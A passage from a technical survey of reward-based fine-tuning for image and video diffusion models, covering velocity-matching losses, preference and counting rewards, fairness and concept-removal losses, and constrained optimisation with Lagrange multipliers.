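DanceGRPO also learned from a reward of 1 for images with an HPSv2.1 score above 0.28 and 0 for all others. This reward is flat on both sides of the threshold, so direct backpropagation would produce a gradient of zero.

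A single score for a whole rollout doesn't show which steps raised or lowered it. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers building on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, and many address this problem. TreeGRPO, for example, splits a rollout into several branches partway through. The branches share their earlier steps, so differences in their final scores must come from the steps after the split. This made training 2.4 times faster.

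### Weighting the ordinary denoising loss

A newer group of methods doesn't need step probabilities at all. The program generates an image with any sampler, scores it and converts the score into a weight w, which is positive for better images and negative for worse ones. It then adds fresh noise to the image, as in pre-training, and minimises

w·‖v_θ(x_t) − (ε − x_0)‖² + a·‖v_θ(x_t) − v_anchor(x_t)‖²

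The first term is the flow-matching loss multiplied by w. It trains the network to denoise towards good images and away from bad ones. The second term, with strength a, keeps the network near an anchor, such as the reference model.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose this general loss and call it reward-based velocity matching (RVM). They prove that three earlier methods make the same updates as RVM with particular choices of weight and anchor.

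| Method | Weight w | Anchor | Anchor strength a |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | between −1 and 1 | moving average of the trained model | b − w |
| Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) | advantage | reference model | constant |
| Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM) | normalised reward | reference model | 1 |
| RVM | any | any, or none | any |

The three methods started from different arguments. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) converts each score into a probability that the image is good, then trains two mirrored velocities, one on good images and one on bad, as FlowCPO later did. The constant b sets how far the two velocities lie from the moving average. In the loss above, w and a sum to b, which is positive, so the loss has a finite minimum even for a bad image. For the four scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a scale of 0.5, the weights are again +1, −1, −1 and +1.

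The bad images were essential. When Zheng's team trained only on the good ones, the reward collapsed almost at once. By contrast, training on good outputs alone works fairly well for language models.

AWM starts with a policy gradient for the finished image and replaces the unknown log-likelihood with the bound from the denoising loss. The doubts about that bound in preference training apply here too, although the update is a reasonable weighted regression in its own right.

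Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, start from the reward-tilted distribution. Adjoint Matching needs the gradient of the expected final reward with respect to the noisy state. RAM obtains it with the score-function identity, using only the reward itself, and trains the network towards

v_ref(x_t) + r(x_0)·((ε − x_0) − v_θ(x_t))

with a stop-gradient on the whole target. The derivation leaves out one term, the gradient of the remaining control cost, because estimating it adds too much noise or computation. RAM therefore reaches the tilted distribution exactly only in special cases, such as a Gaussian reference with a linear reward. In general the two agree closely when the reward is weak and can differ when it is strong.

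### Gains and costs

Bergmeister's team compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training a separate model for each task. The ImageReward columns show general quality on unrelated prompts after training on GenEval or text.

| Method | GenEval | Updates | ImageReward | Text accuracy | Updates | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 | – | 0.82 | 0.56 | – | 0.82 |
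| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | over 5,000 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1,200 | 0.95 |
| AWM | 0.83 | 300 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 200 | −0.85 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 900 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 100 | −0.97 |
| RAM | 0.97 | 270 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 60 | 0.44 |

Training on GenEval took more than 3,500 GPU-hours with Flow-GRPO and about 180 with RAM. Each update took a similar amount of compute (0.70 GPU-hours with Flow-GRPO and 0.66 with RAM), but RAM used far fewer updates. One reason is that RAM adds noise to each finished image eight separate times, whereas the noisy states in a Flow-GRPO rollout are closely related and provide less training signal.

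All three newer methods drew words more accurately than Flow-GRPO, but training on such a narrow reward made their other images worse. RAM's advantage in quality may be partly due to the evaluation. Its images were generated with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The AWM and DiffusionNFT images were generated without guidance because it lowered their task scores. The AWM results also depend on the setup. Bergmeister's team used fewer prompts per update than AWM's developers and got lower scores than the developers had published. Choi and colleagues cite a text accuracy of only 0.80 for AWM.

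DiffusionNFT's best-known result, reported by Zheng and colleagues, is a rise in GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 updates. Before this training, the model scores 0.24 without guidance but 0.63 with it, which is how people normally use the model. The trained model no longer needs guidance, which roughly halves the compute needed to generate an image. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

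Choi and colleagues used RVM to train Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter video model, in about 525 GPU-hours. The resulting model scored 84.13 on VBench, a broad test of video quality, compared with 79.46 for DanceGRPO and 83.10 for the original model with guidance. Choi and colleagues estimate that DanceGRPO's run would take 6,171 GPU-hours, but much of that difference comes from its longer training and larger batches. With equal batch sizes, a DanceGRPO update took 2.5 times as much compute as an RVM update.

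The choice of reward mattered more than the choice of method. When Choi's team used only a standard set of video rewards, a measure of movement fell from 54 to 3, and the videos became almost still. Adding a reward for movement raised it to 75.

### Two meanings of "differentiable objective"

These methods all train by gradient descent on a differentiable loss without differentiating the reward. The reward score enters the loss as a constant, and the gradient comes from differentiating either the network's predicted velocity or the log-probability of a sampling step.

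The average reward can be differentiable even when the reward is not. Suppose a model's output is normally distributed with mean m and variance 1, and the reward is 1 for positive outputs and 0 for the rest. The reward's gradient is zero everywhere except at 0, where it doesn't exist. The average reward is the probability of a positive output, which rises smoothly with m, at a rate of 0.40 when m = 0. Policy gradient methods estimate this slope from samples.

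"Differentiable objective" can mean that the loss has a gradient with respect to the network's weights, which is true of every method described so far. It can also mean that the reward has a gradient with respect to the output, which only some methods need, including direct reward backpropagation and Adjoint Matching. The form of the loss doesn't show whether a method needs reward gradients. *MEND* (2026), for example, trains the network to match velocities, much as RVM does, but uses reward gradients to construct the targets. With an equal training budget, it reached a higher PickScore than DiffusionNFT.

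## Which criteria can be scored by a differentiable function

Methods that use reward gradients, such as direct reward backpropagation and Adjoint Matching, can handle only criteria that a differentiable function can score. Researchers disagree about how much this rules out. Clark and colleagues argue that many rewards are already differentiable, and that developers can write or approximate others in a differentiable form. Supporters of score-only training point to exact counts and correct spelling, where the obvious score has no useful gradient.

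A reward has to pass three tests before these methods can rely on it:

1. The score has a gradient with respect to the output.
2. The gradient is informative. A threshold fails here, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.
3. The score keeps its meaning on outputs unlike those its developers used to build it. Training changes the outputs, so it can soon produce unfamiliar ones.

These tests apply to criteria for a single output. A criterion for a whole set of outputs, such as an even mix of men and women among pictures of doctors, needs other kinds of loss, which the next section covers.

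### Scorers that predict human choices

The most common rewards are neural networks that predict which of two images people will choose. Developers start from a network that already relates images to text and train it on recorded choices with the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the discussion of Diffusion-DPO, except that r is now a separate network. Its operations are differentiable, so the score has a gradient with respect to every pixel.

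ImageReward and PickScore were trained on the preferences of different groups of people. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues worked with a data annotation company, whose trained annotators ranked four to nine images for each prompt, producing 136,892 comparisons. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) instead built a web app where people wrote their own prompts and repeatedly chose between two images. They trained PickScore on 583,747 of these choices from 4,375 users.

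HPSv2, whose version 2.1 is the training reward in many of the experiments above, also learned from human choices between generated images. The dataset for its successor, HPSv3, has 1.17 million comparisons and includes both real and generated images, according to *PosterReward* (2026). In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a newer scorer on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare images without knowing which model made them. The votes cover more than 100 image generators and run to June 2026.

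*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* tested four of these scorers on 54,170 held-out pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer ranked the preferred image higher, so guessing would give 50%. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets used to train HPSv2 and HPSv3, and GenAI-Bench is a separate benchmark.

| Scorer | ImageReward data | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench |
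|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.2 | 74.0 | 58.7 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 62.7 | 79.4 | 65.7 | 70.0 |
| HPSv2 | 65.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| HPSv3 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 |

HPSv2 scores 18 points lower on the newer HPDv3 than on its own dataset, HPDv2. Part of the drop comes from harder pairs, since every scorer does worse on HPDv3. But HPSv3, which was trained on HPDv3, drops only 9 points, so training on similar images also matters.

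People also disagree with one another, so a figure near 65% is not necessarily poor. Xu's annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and ImageReward matched their choices at about the same rate. On the Pick-a-Pic test, which gives partial credit for ties, PickScore scored 70.5% and human experts 68.0%. Random guessing and the aesthetic score from the early fine-tuning experiments both scored 56.8%.

A scorer that ranks ordinary images correctly may still misjudge the images that training produces. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that these scorers compress many preferences into one number, which a generator can raise by changing brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt. Ban's team randomly varied all three properties when training its scorer. Even so, when the team trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on that score alone, the score kept rising after image quality had levelled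 off and begun to fall.

### Matching an image to its prompt

The simplest measure of image–text match comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into two vectors. The score is the inner product of these vectors, multiplied by a constant. PickScore has the same form. This kind of score is differentiable and changes gradually with the pixels, but it can fail to distinguish "a cup above a plate" from "a plate above a cup".

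*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness by giving each scorer one image with a correct and an incorrect caption. Attractiveness can't affect the result, because the image is the same for both captions. The table shows how often each scorer rated the correct caption higher and how often it matched human choices between images. Guessing would again give 50%.

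| Scorer | Human choices | Same objects, rearranged | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The first four scorers perform close to chance on position. Their gradients may improve an image in other ways, but they do little to move the cup above the plate.

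Su's team asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This probability is a differentiable function of the pixels, whereas the written answer changes abruptly from "No" to "Yes". The gradient is weak when the model is nearly certain. If p is the probability of "Yes", its slope with respect to the model's internal score for that answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.001, so an image that is clearly wrong gets almost no gradient. Using the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the reward removes that factor.

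Qwen2.5-VL was the best at checking captions and the worst at predicting human choices. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was trained from Qwen2.5-VL, and they conclude that preference training weakened its visual understanding. *Latent Reward Registers* lists an earlier model, Qwen2-VL, as the base for HPSv3, so the comparison may not be exact. But Su and colleagues saw the same loss when they trained another vision-language model on preferences themselves.

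To fix this, the team added 37,444 pairs, each with one image and two captions, to about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs. The resulting scorer reached 66.3% accuracy on human choices and kept much more of its visual understanding than other preference scorers. Training with this scorer also produced better GenEval results than training with the others. The training used DiffusionNFT, which does not use the scorer's gradients, so the experiment tested only the scores.

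### Object detectors and compressibility

An object detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. Clark and colleagues trained a diffusion model to reduce the sum of the confidences for "a person" and "people", together with the areas of the boxes. Before training, most of the model's pictures of a farmers' market had people in the background, and afterwards they showed only vegetables. Clark and colleagues also raised the confidences for "strawberry" to add strawberries to a bowl of fruit. A sum suits both criteria because neither requires an exact number of objects.

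The same team trained the generator so that a standard image classifier would label pictures of a mouse as a cat. The animals kept most of their original shape but acquired cat-like textures, and the classifier labeled them as cats. The classifier's score had an informative gradient, but a higher score no longer meant that the picture showed a cat.

Compressibility doesn't depend on a learned judge. Common JPEG software returns no gradient, so Clark and colleagues wrote differentiable versions of the compression step e and the decompression step d. Their reward was

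r(x_0) = −‖x_0 − d(e(x_0))‖²

Training on a formula that measures how much detail compression destroys produced simple images with plain backgrounds. The formula has the same meaning for any image, however unusual, but it does not measure file size. Images that lose less detail usually have smaller files, but an image could survive compression almost unchanged and still need a large file.

### Counting three cups

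Suppose a prompt asks for three cups, and a detector finds candidates with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. A program that counts confidences above 0.5 returns 2. If a small change to the image raises the lowest confidence to 0.31, the count is still 2, so the gradient is zero.

Adding the confidences gives 2.0. The same small change now raises the total to 2.01, so training can use the gradient to move the total towards 3. Three clear cups with confidences of 1.0 each meet that target, but so do ten faint shapes with confidences of 0.3 each, even though their hard count is zero.

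A closer approximation passes each confidence p through a steep curve before adding:

soft count = Σ σ(20·(p − 0.5))

| Confidences | Hard count | Plain sum | Soft count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.02 |
| three at 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| ten at 0.3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| six at 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |

The curve removes the reward for very faint shapes, but six half-convincing cups still give a perfect score. A steeper curve reduces this problem and approximates the hard count more closely, but its gradient is weaker and less useful. At a confidence of 0.3, the slope is 0.35 with the factor of 20 and about 0.0000002 with a factor of 100.

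In *Iterative Object Count Optimization for Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Zafar, Wolf and Schwartz (2024) adjusted an extra token in the prompt, without changing the generator's weights, to bring a soft count closer to the requested number. They computed the soft count with CLIP-Count, a model that marks where objects are likely to be and adds up the marks. The average error fell from 15.6 objects to 4.1 when measured by CLIP-Count, but only from 14.9 to 11.4 when measured by YOLO, a separate detector.

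Their workaround rescales the soft count before each update so that its total equals the detector's count. The detector then determines whether there are too many or too few objects, and the soft count supplies the gradient. This reduced the YOLO error to 7.7, although the CLIP-Count error rose to 9.3. However, if the detector finds nothing, as would happen with the ten faint shapes, the scaling factor is zero and the counting gradient disappears. Zafar and colleagues also added an image–text score, because optimising the count alone could corrupt the image's content, especially with older generators.

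In *YOLO-Count*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a better differentiable counter. It is trained to predict a map in which each object's pixels add up to 1, whatever the object's size, so the sum of the whole map is the count. Earlier counters placed a blob of arbitrary width on each object and tended to overcount large ones. On one test with unfamiliar kinds of object, YOLO-Count's average error was 3.28, against 3.53 for CountGD, a strong counter that relies on detection. CountGD did better on a standard counting benchmark, with an error of 12.98 against 14.80.

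The team then asked an image generator for 25, 50, 75 or 100 objects and counted the objects in the images by hand. Adjusting a prompt token with YOLO-Count's gradient gave counts closest to the requested numbers. CountGD has no usable gradient for its count, so the team substituted a loss that raised the probability of the target number. This did not correct the count and made the images worse. YOLO-Count still has a smaller version of the cup problem because its loss depends only on the total, so two regions that each contribute 0.5 count the same as one complete object.

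### Spelling, checklists and personal taste

Flow-GRPO's text reward has the same weakness as the hard count because it depends on a whole number of corrections. A developer could instead reward the probability that a text-recognition model assigns to each correct letter. This would supply a gradient, but the model may assign high probabilities to marks that people can't read.

Programmatic checks like GenEval combine several pass/fail decisions. Ban and colleagues wrote checklists for 10,000 prompts, with about 182,000 yes/no questions in total, and a vision-language model answered them for each generated image. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. With 18 questions, it can take only 19 values, and it stays constant until an answer changes.

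The answer probabilities could provide a gradient here too, but Ban's team used DiffusionNFT, which needs only the scores. Training on these checklists together with the preference scorer raised FLUX.2-dev's Arena rating from 1,133 to 1,202. Because the rating comes from blind user votes, this is good evidence that training on reward scores alone, without their gradients, can improve a recent model in ways people notice.

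A person's own verdict on an image has no formula to differentiate, so a differentiable function has to predict it, and the prompt and image may not contain enough information to do so. Kirstain and colleagues point out that users have an idea in mind that the prompt may describe incompletely and that outside judges don't know. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) addresses differences in taste by fitting a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users and testing it on 50 held-out choices. A personal reward can capture someone's taste for muted colours, but past choices may not reveal what that person wants from a new prompt.

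### Learning a differentiable substitute

If a criterion has no convenient approximation, developers can train a network to imitate its scores. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) does this for image generators that need only two sampling steps. Policy gradients work poorly on these models because the second step is deterministic, so only the first step has a probability that training can adjust.

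Their method, LaSRO, works as follows:

1. Generate several images for a prompt and score them with the black-box reward.
2. Select a better and a worse image, and train the substitute to rank them with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Train the generator with the substitute's gradient.
4. Retrain the substitute on the generator's new images, then return to step 3.

The substitute takes latents as input, the compressed codes that many generators denoise instead of pixels. Gradients therefore don't have to pass through the decoder that turns a code into an image, which saves memory and time. Step 4 addresses unfamiliar outputs, and leaving it out gave worse results.

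Jia's team tested LaSRO on two rewards that have no gradient. One was based on yes/no questions about objects and their attributes, and the other on a comparison of the prompt with an automatic caption of the image. LaSRO beat a method that repeatedly retrains the model on its own best images, while the other score-only methods were unstable. The team also treated ImageReward as a black box. LaSRO raised the score of a two-step model from 0.78 to 1.00, and the best competing method reached 0.84. Surprisingly, the gradient of LaSRO's substitute reward worked better than ImageReward's own. The team thinks this is partly because LaSRO tolerates noise in the reward it imitates.

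Rankings omit how much better one image is than another, so the substitute trained on them may not distinguish a slightly better image from a much better one. As with GRPO, a prompt whose images all score the same provides no training signal.

### Reading the reward from a noisy state

The scorers described so far, including LaSRO's substitute, evaluate finished images or their codes. *Latent Reward Registers*, from August 2026, builds a differentiable score for the noisy intermediate states. It adds 32 learned tokens, called registers, to a frozen diffusion model. In the first 12 layers of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the registers collect information from the model's image and text features but pass none back, so the model's velocity doesn't change. A small network then converts the registers into a score.

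The team trained the registers on pairs of finished images with the same noise mixed into both, rewarding them for matching the ranking that HPSv3 or ImageReward gave the clean versions. At t = 0.8, where a sample is mostly noise, the registers matched human choices on 68.3% of pairs, averaged over the four datasets in the first table. On clean images, HPSv3 matched 74.8% and ImageReward 65.3%.

The score's gradient at a noisy state gives a training target for the next step:

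x_target = x_ref + α·s·g

Here x_ref is the sample the reference model would produce next, g is the gradient rescaled to a standard size, s is the typical size of the reference model's step, and α sets the strength of the correction. The generator learns to reach this target at states from its own rollouts, without backpropagation through the sampler. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this training raised the HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 11.57, compared with 11.20 for AlignProp and 10.26 for Flow-GRPO. It also raised a separate measure of image quality from 73.2 to 74.9, whereas AlignProp lowered it to 68.1.

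The registers make a reward usable at more noise levels but don't extend it to new criteria. They copy the rankings of existing scorers, with a rank correlation between 0.76 and 0.83, so they can also learn those scorers' mistakes about position and number. The team leaves objective criteria such as spatial reasoning and physical plausibility to future work.

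## Fairness, content removal and hard constraints as loss terms

The rewards described so far score one output at a time, so they cannot measure whether a model draws men and women equally often. Developers may also want a model to stop producing some kinds of content altogether, or to meet a minimum standard regardless of how it scores on other measures. Researchers have written losses for all three criteria, mostly by adapting the methods in earlier sections.

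### Matching proportions across a batch

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for pictures of people in 50 occupations. For the average occupation, the shares of men and women differed by 67 percentage points, as in a split of about five to one. The team treats fairness as matching a target distribution that the user chooses. Its distributional alignment loss works on a batch of images for one prompt:

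1. A classifier estimates the probability that each image belongs to each class, such as male or female.
2. The program assigns every image a target class, so that the batch matches the target distribution with the smallest total change in those probabilities.
3. Each image contributes a loss of −log p, where p is the classifier's probability for the assigned class.

Suppose the classifier labels eight of ten pictures of doctors as male and two as female, and the target is five of each. The assignment that requires the least change keeps the five most clearly male pictures as male and gives the other three a female target. If one of those three has a 60% probability of being male, its loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92, and the gradient changes the picture to make "female" more probable. The assignment is a constant in the loss, so each image has its own gradient even though the criterion applies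 to the whole batch.

Demanding exactly five of each would be too strict, because even a perfectly balanced model produces that split in only about a quarter of batches of ten. The method instead draws the ten target classes at random, finds the assignment to images that requires the least total change, and averages over all such draws. It then ignores any image that receives the same target in fewer than 80% of the draws. In the example, the three borderline images receive a female target in 62%, 83% and 95% of draws, so the loss pushes only the last two to change.

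Two other terms limit side effects. One keeps each image close to what the original model generates from the same starting noise, and is weighted less for images that need to change. The other compares each generated face with the most similar face in a set of real photographs.

In a simple test, backpropagating the exact gradient through the sampler had not reduced the loss after 1,000 updates. The team attributes this to the long product of Jacobians. Its adjusted gradient treats the input to each step as a constant, as DRTune does, and gives every step equal weight.

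The team trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The table gives the average difference between the shares of any two groups, so 0 means perfect balance.

| Attributes balanced in training | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The loss corrects only the attributes it targets. Balancing race alone slightly widened the gender gap, and balancing both race and gender reduced the share of older people from 20% to 15%. Adding a target of 25% older people brought the average share to 24.8%. The team applied that target within each gender and racial group, because otherwise the model could have met it by making all the older people black men. The training prompts followed a fixed template, and the effect was weaker on a more varied set of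 40 prompts from a public dataset of captioned images, where the racial gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

A greater weakness is that the model can learn to fool the classifier. When Xudong Shen and colleagues trained the denoising network itself, the classifier labeled some faces as the opposite gender from the one people saw, and skin texture got worse. They recommend instead training the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt. This reduced the gender gap to 0.23, compared with 0.22 when training the denoising network.

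### Who chooses the proportions

The loss works with any target proportions, so someone has to decide which are right. Pictures of nurses could show equal numbers of men and women, or match the actual workforce. Shen's team argues that views of fairness differ between contexts and that equality may not always be the best goal, so it criticises earlier methods for weakening biased associations without giving users control over the result. But a target built into the weights applies to everyone who later uses the model. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) instead adjusts the proportions during sampling, which would let each operator choose a different target without retraining.

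The choice of categories matters as much as the percentages. Shen's team used two genders and merged seven racial categories into four because its classifiers could not reliably distinguish some of them. One of the four groups combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino people, so a model could meet the target without ever drawing a Middle Eastern person. The team acknowledges that defining groups by facial appearance may marginalise people with atypical features, and says it knows of no fully satisfactory alternative.

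### Training a model away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs neither example images nor a separate classifier. It starts from a target distribution that makes images of an unwanted concept c less likely:

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) / p_ref(c | x)^η

Here p_ref(c | x) is the probability that image x shows the concept, according to the pretrained model, and η is the strength of removal. This is a reward-tilted distribution with the reward −log p_ref(c | x) and β = 1/η. By Bayes' rule, p_ref(c | x) is proportional to p_ref(x | c)/p_ref(x). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

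∇log p(x) = ∇log p_ref(x) − η·(∇log p_ref(x | c) − ∇log p_ref(x))

At a noisy state, the gradient of the log-probability is the ideal noise prediction multiplied by a negative constant. Gandikota's team therefore replaces each gradient with the frozen model's corresponding prediction:

ε_target = ε_ref(x_t) − η·(ε_ref(x_t, c) − ε_ref(x_t))

The loss is the squared error ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_target‖². Suppose the frozen model predicts a noise value of 0.2 for some pixel without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". The prompt adds 0.3, so with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. After training, the prompt "nudity" moves the image away from nudity by as much as it used to move it closer. The result only approximates the tilted distribution, because tilting clean images and then adding noise is not the same as tilting the noisy images directly.

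The model being trained generates the noisy states through partial rollouts, and 1,000 updates, each using one state, are enough. To remove an artist's style, the method trains only the layers through which the prompt enters the network, so that other styles change little. To remove nudity, it trains the remaining layers, because the model can produce nude images even when not prompted to.

On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 796 images with exposed body parts, according to an automatic detector. ESD reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had retrained the model on filtered data at a cost of 150,000 GPU-hours, still produced 417. Stronger removal did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects, measured here by how often a classifier recognised them:

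| Strength η | Nudity removed | Fall in object recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The team also removed ten kinds of object, training a separate model for each. The classifier's accuracy on the removed object fell from 78% to 13% on average, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. The model trained to remove French horns almost stopped drawing them but lost the most accuracy on the other objects, while the model trained to remove churches often left out the crosses and still drew the building. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for replacing the removed concept with unrelated ones and for disrupting the layout of other images. The ESD loss does little to prevent such damage because it trains the model only on the prompt for the unwanted concept.

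### Preference pairs for safety

Removing one concept at a time is impractical when a developer has hundreds to remove. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 723 harmful concepts with Diffusion-DPO. A language model writes an unsafe prompt for a concept, then makes it safe with as few changes as possible. The image generator produces an image from each prompt, and the two images form a preference pair without human judges.

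Training uses each pair twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe prompt, and the safe image is the preferred one both times. The unsafe prompt teaches the model to leave out the harmful part of a request, while the safe prompt helps it keep following ordinary prompts. Without the safe-prompt term, 16% of images after training were unsafe instead of 7%, and ordinary images matched their prompts less closely.

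The content of the preferred image also mattered. Language models usually learn to refuse unsafe requests, and the visual equivalent would be a black picture. Training with black pictures as the preferred images left 21% of images unsafe and reduced image quality. A matching safe image probably works better because it differs from the unsafe one mainly in the harmful content.

Runtao Liu and colleagues train a separate set of low-rank weights for each of seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. They then merge the sets, taking each unit's weights from the category in which that unit is most often the most active. The merged model produced unsafe images for 4% to 9% of prompts, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% when they trained a single set on all seven categories.

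The next table compares the method with ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns give the share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe. FID and CLIPScore measure image quality and prompt matching on ordinary captions.

| Method | AlignGuard's test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
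| ESD | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are the fairer tests, because people wrote their prompts independently of AlignGuard's training data. ESD was also at a disadvantage because it collapsed when the team tried to remove all 723 concepts, so they removed only the seven category names. AlignGuard's 7% is close to the lowest figure the detectors can give, as they flag about 6% of images even for ordinary captions. On the larger model SDXL, AlignGuard cut the unsafe share on its own test prompts from 49% to 9%, but FID rose from 68.9 to 75.2, a much greater loss of quality than on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

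*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) builds on the Diffusion-DPO loss to adapt safety to individual users. Like fairness targets, this raises the question of who should set the standard. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats concept removal in flow-matching models as a reward-maximisation problem. Gandikota's team presented removal from the weights as permanent, but removed content has often proved recoverable. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) describes concept removal as fragile under later fine-tuning.

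### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

A weighted sum allows a high score on one term to make up for a low score on another. A model could therefore break a safety limit whenever the gain in beauty was large enough. Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, look instead for the model closest to the reference whose average rewards all reach a required level:

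minimise KL(p ‖ p_ref) subject to E_p[r_j(x)] ≥ b_j for every reward j

Each requirement has a Lagrange multiplier λ_j, a weight that the training program adjusts by itself. The program alternates between two steps. It first trains the model to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_ref) + Σ λ_j·(b_j − E_p[r_j(x)])

with the multipliers fixed. It then measures the average rewards and updates each multiplier:

λ_j ← max(0, λ_j + γ·(b_j − E_p[r_j(x)]))

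where γ is a step size. A multiplier rises while its reward is below the required level and falls once the reward exceeds it. For fixed multipliers, the best model is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(Σ λ_j·r_j(x)) and rescaled. With one reward, this is the usual reward-tilted distribution with β = 1/λ, so the developer chooses the required level and training finds the right β.

Suppose the reference outputs follow N(0, 1), the reward is the output x itself, and the average reward must be at least 1. The best model for a given λ is then N(λ, 1), whose average reward is λ. With γ = 0.5, the multiplier starts at 0, rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and converges to 1. A fixed weight of 0.5 would give an average reward of only 0.5. A fixed weight of 3 would meet the requirement, but with a KL divergence from the reference of 4.5 instead of the necessary 0.5. The right weight also depends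 on the reference. If the reference outputs followed N(−1, 1), a fixed weight of 1 would give an average reward of 0, while an adjusted multiplier would converge to 2 and meet the requirement.

Multipliers can also enforce fairness during ordinary training. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro, 2024) requires the denoising loss on each under-represented group to stay below a threshold. The paper proves that the ideal model then generates a mixture in which each group's data has extra weight equal to its multiplier, λ_j. In a dataset of celebrity photographs that is 42% male, for example, a multiplier of 0.16 for men would raise the male share to (0.42 + 0.16)/1.16, or 50%.

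In their experiments, the constrained models generated the rarer groups more often, and FID on the celebrity faces improved from 19.6 to 11.6. The method doesn't use a classifier to judge generated images, so training can't exploit a classifier's errors. However, the developer limits a loss rather than a percentage, and the resulting mixture also depends on how varied each group's images are, so an exact 50% share is harder to specify than with the method of Shen's team.

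### Adjusted multipliers against fixed weights

The most direct comparison comes from chemistry. *Constrained Flow Optimization via Sequential Fine-Tuning for Molecular Design* (Gutjahr, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator of drug-like molecules to increase the dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread. The average energy, a rough indicator of stability, had to stay at or below −80 hartrees.

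Their method, CFO, adds a second adjustable number, ρ, to the multiplier. If c(x) is the energy and B its limit, each training round maximises the average of

r(x) − (ρ/2)·max(0, c(x) − B + λ/ρ)²

minus a KL penalty. The program then raises λ if the average energy is too high, lowers it if there is room to spare, and increases ρ if progress is too slow. Adjoint Matching does the training within each round.

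| Training | Dipole moment (debye) | Average energy (hartrees) | Limit met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.55 | about −78 | no |
| Reward only | 8.37 | −78.31 | no |
| Fixed weight 0.01 | 8.34 | −78.94 | no |
| Fixed weight 50 | 6.69 | −80 or lower | yes |
| CFO | 8.39 | −82.28 | yes |

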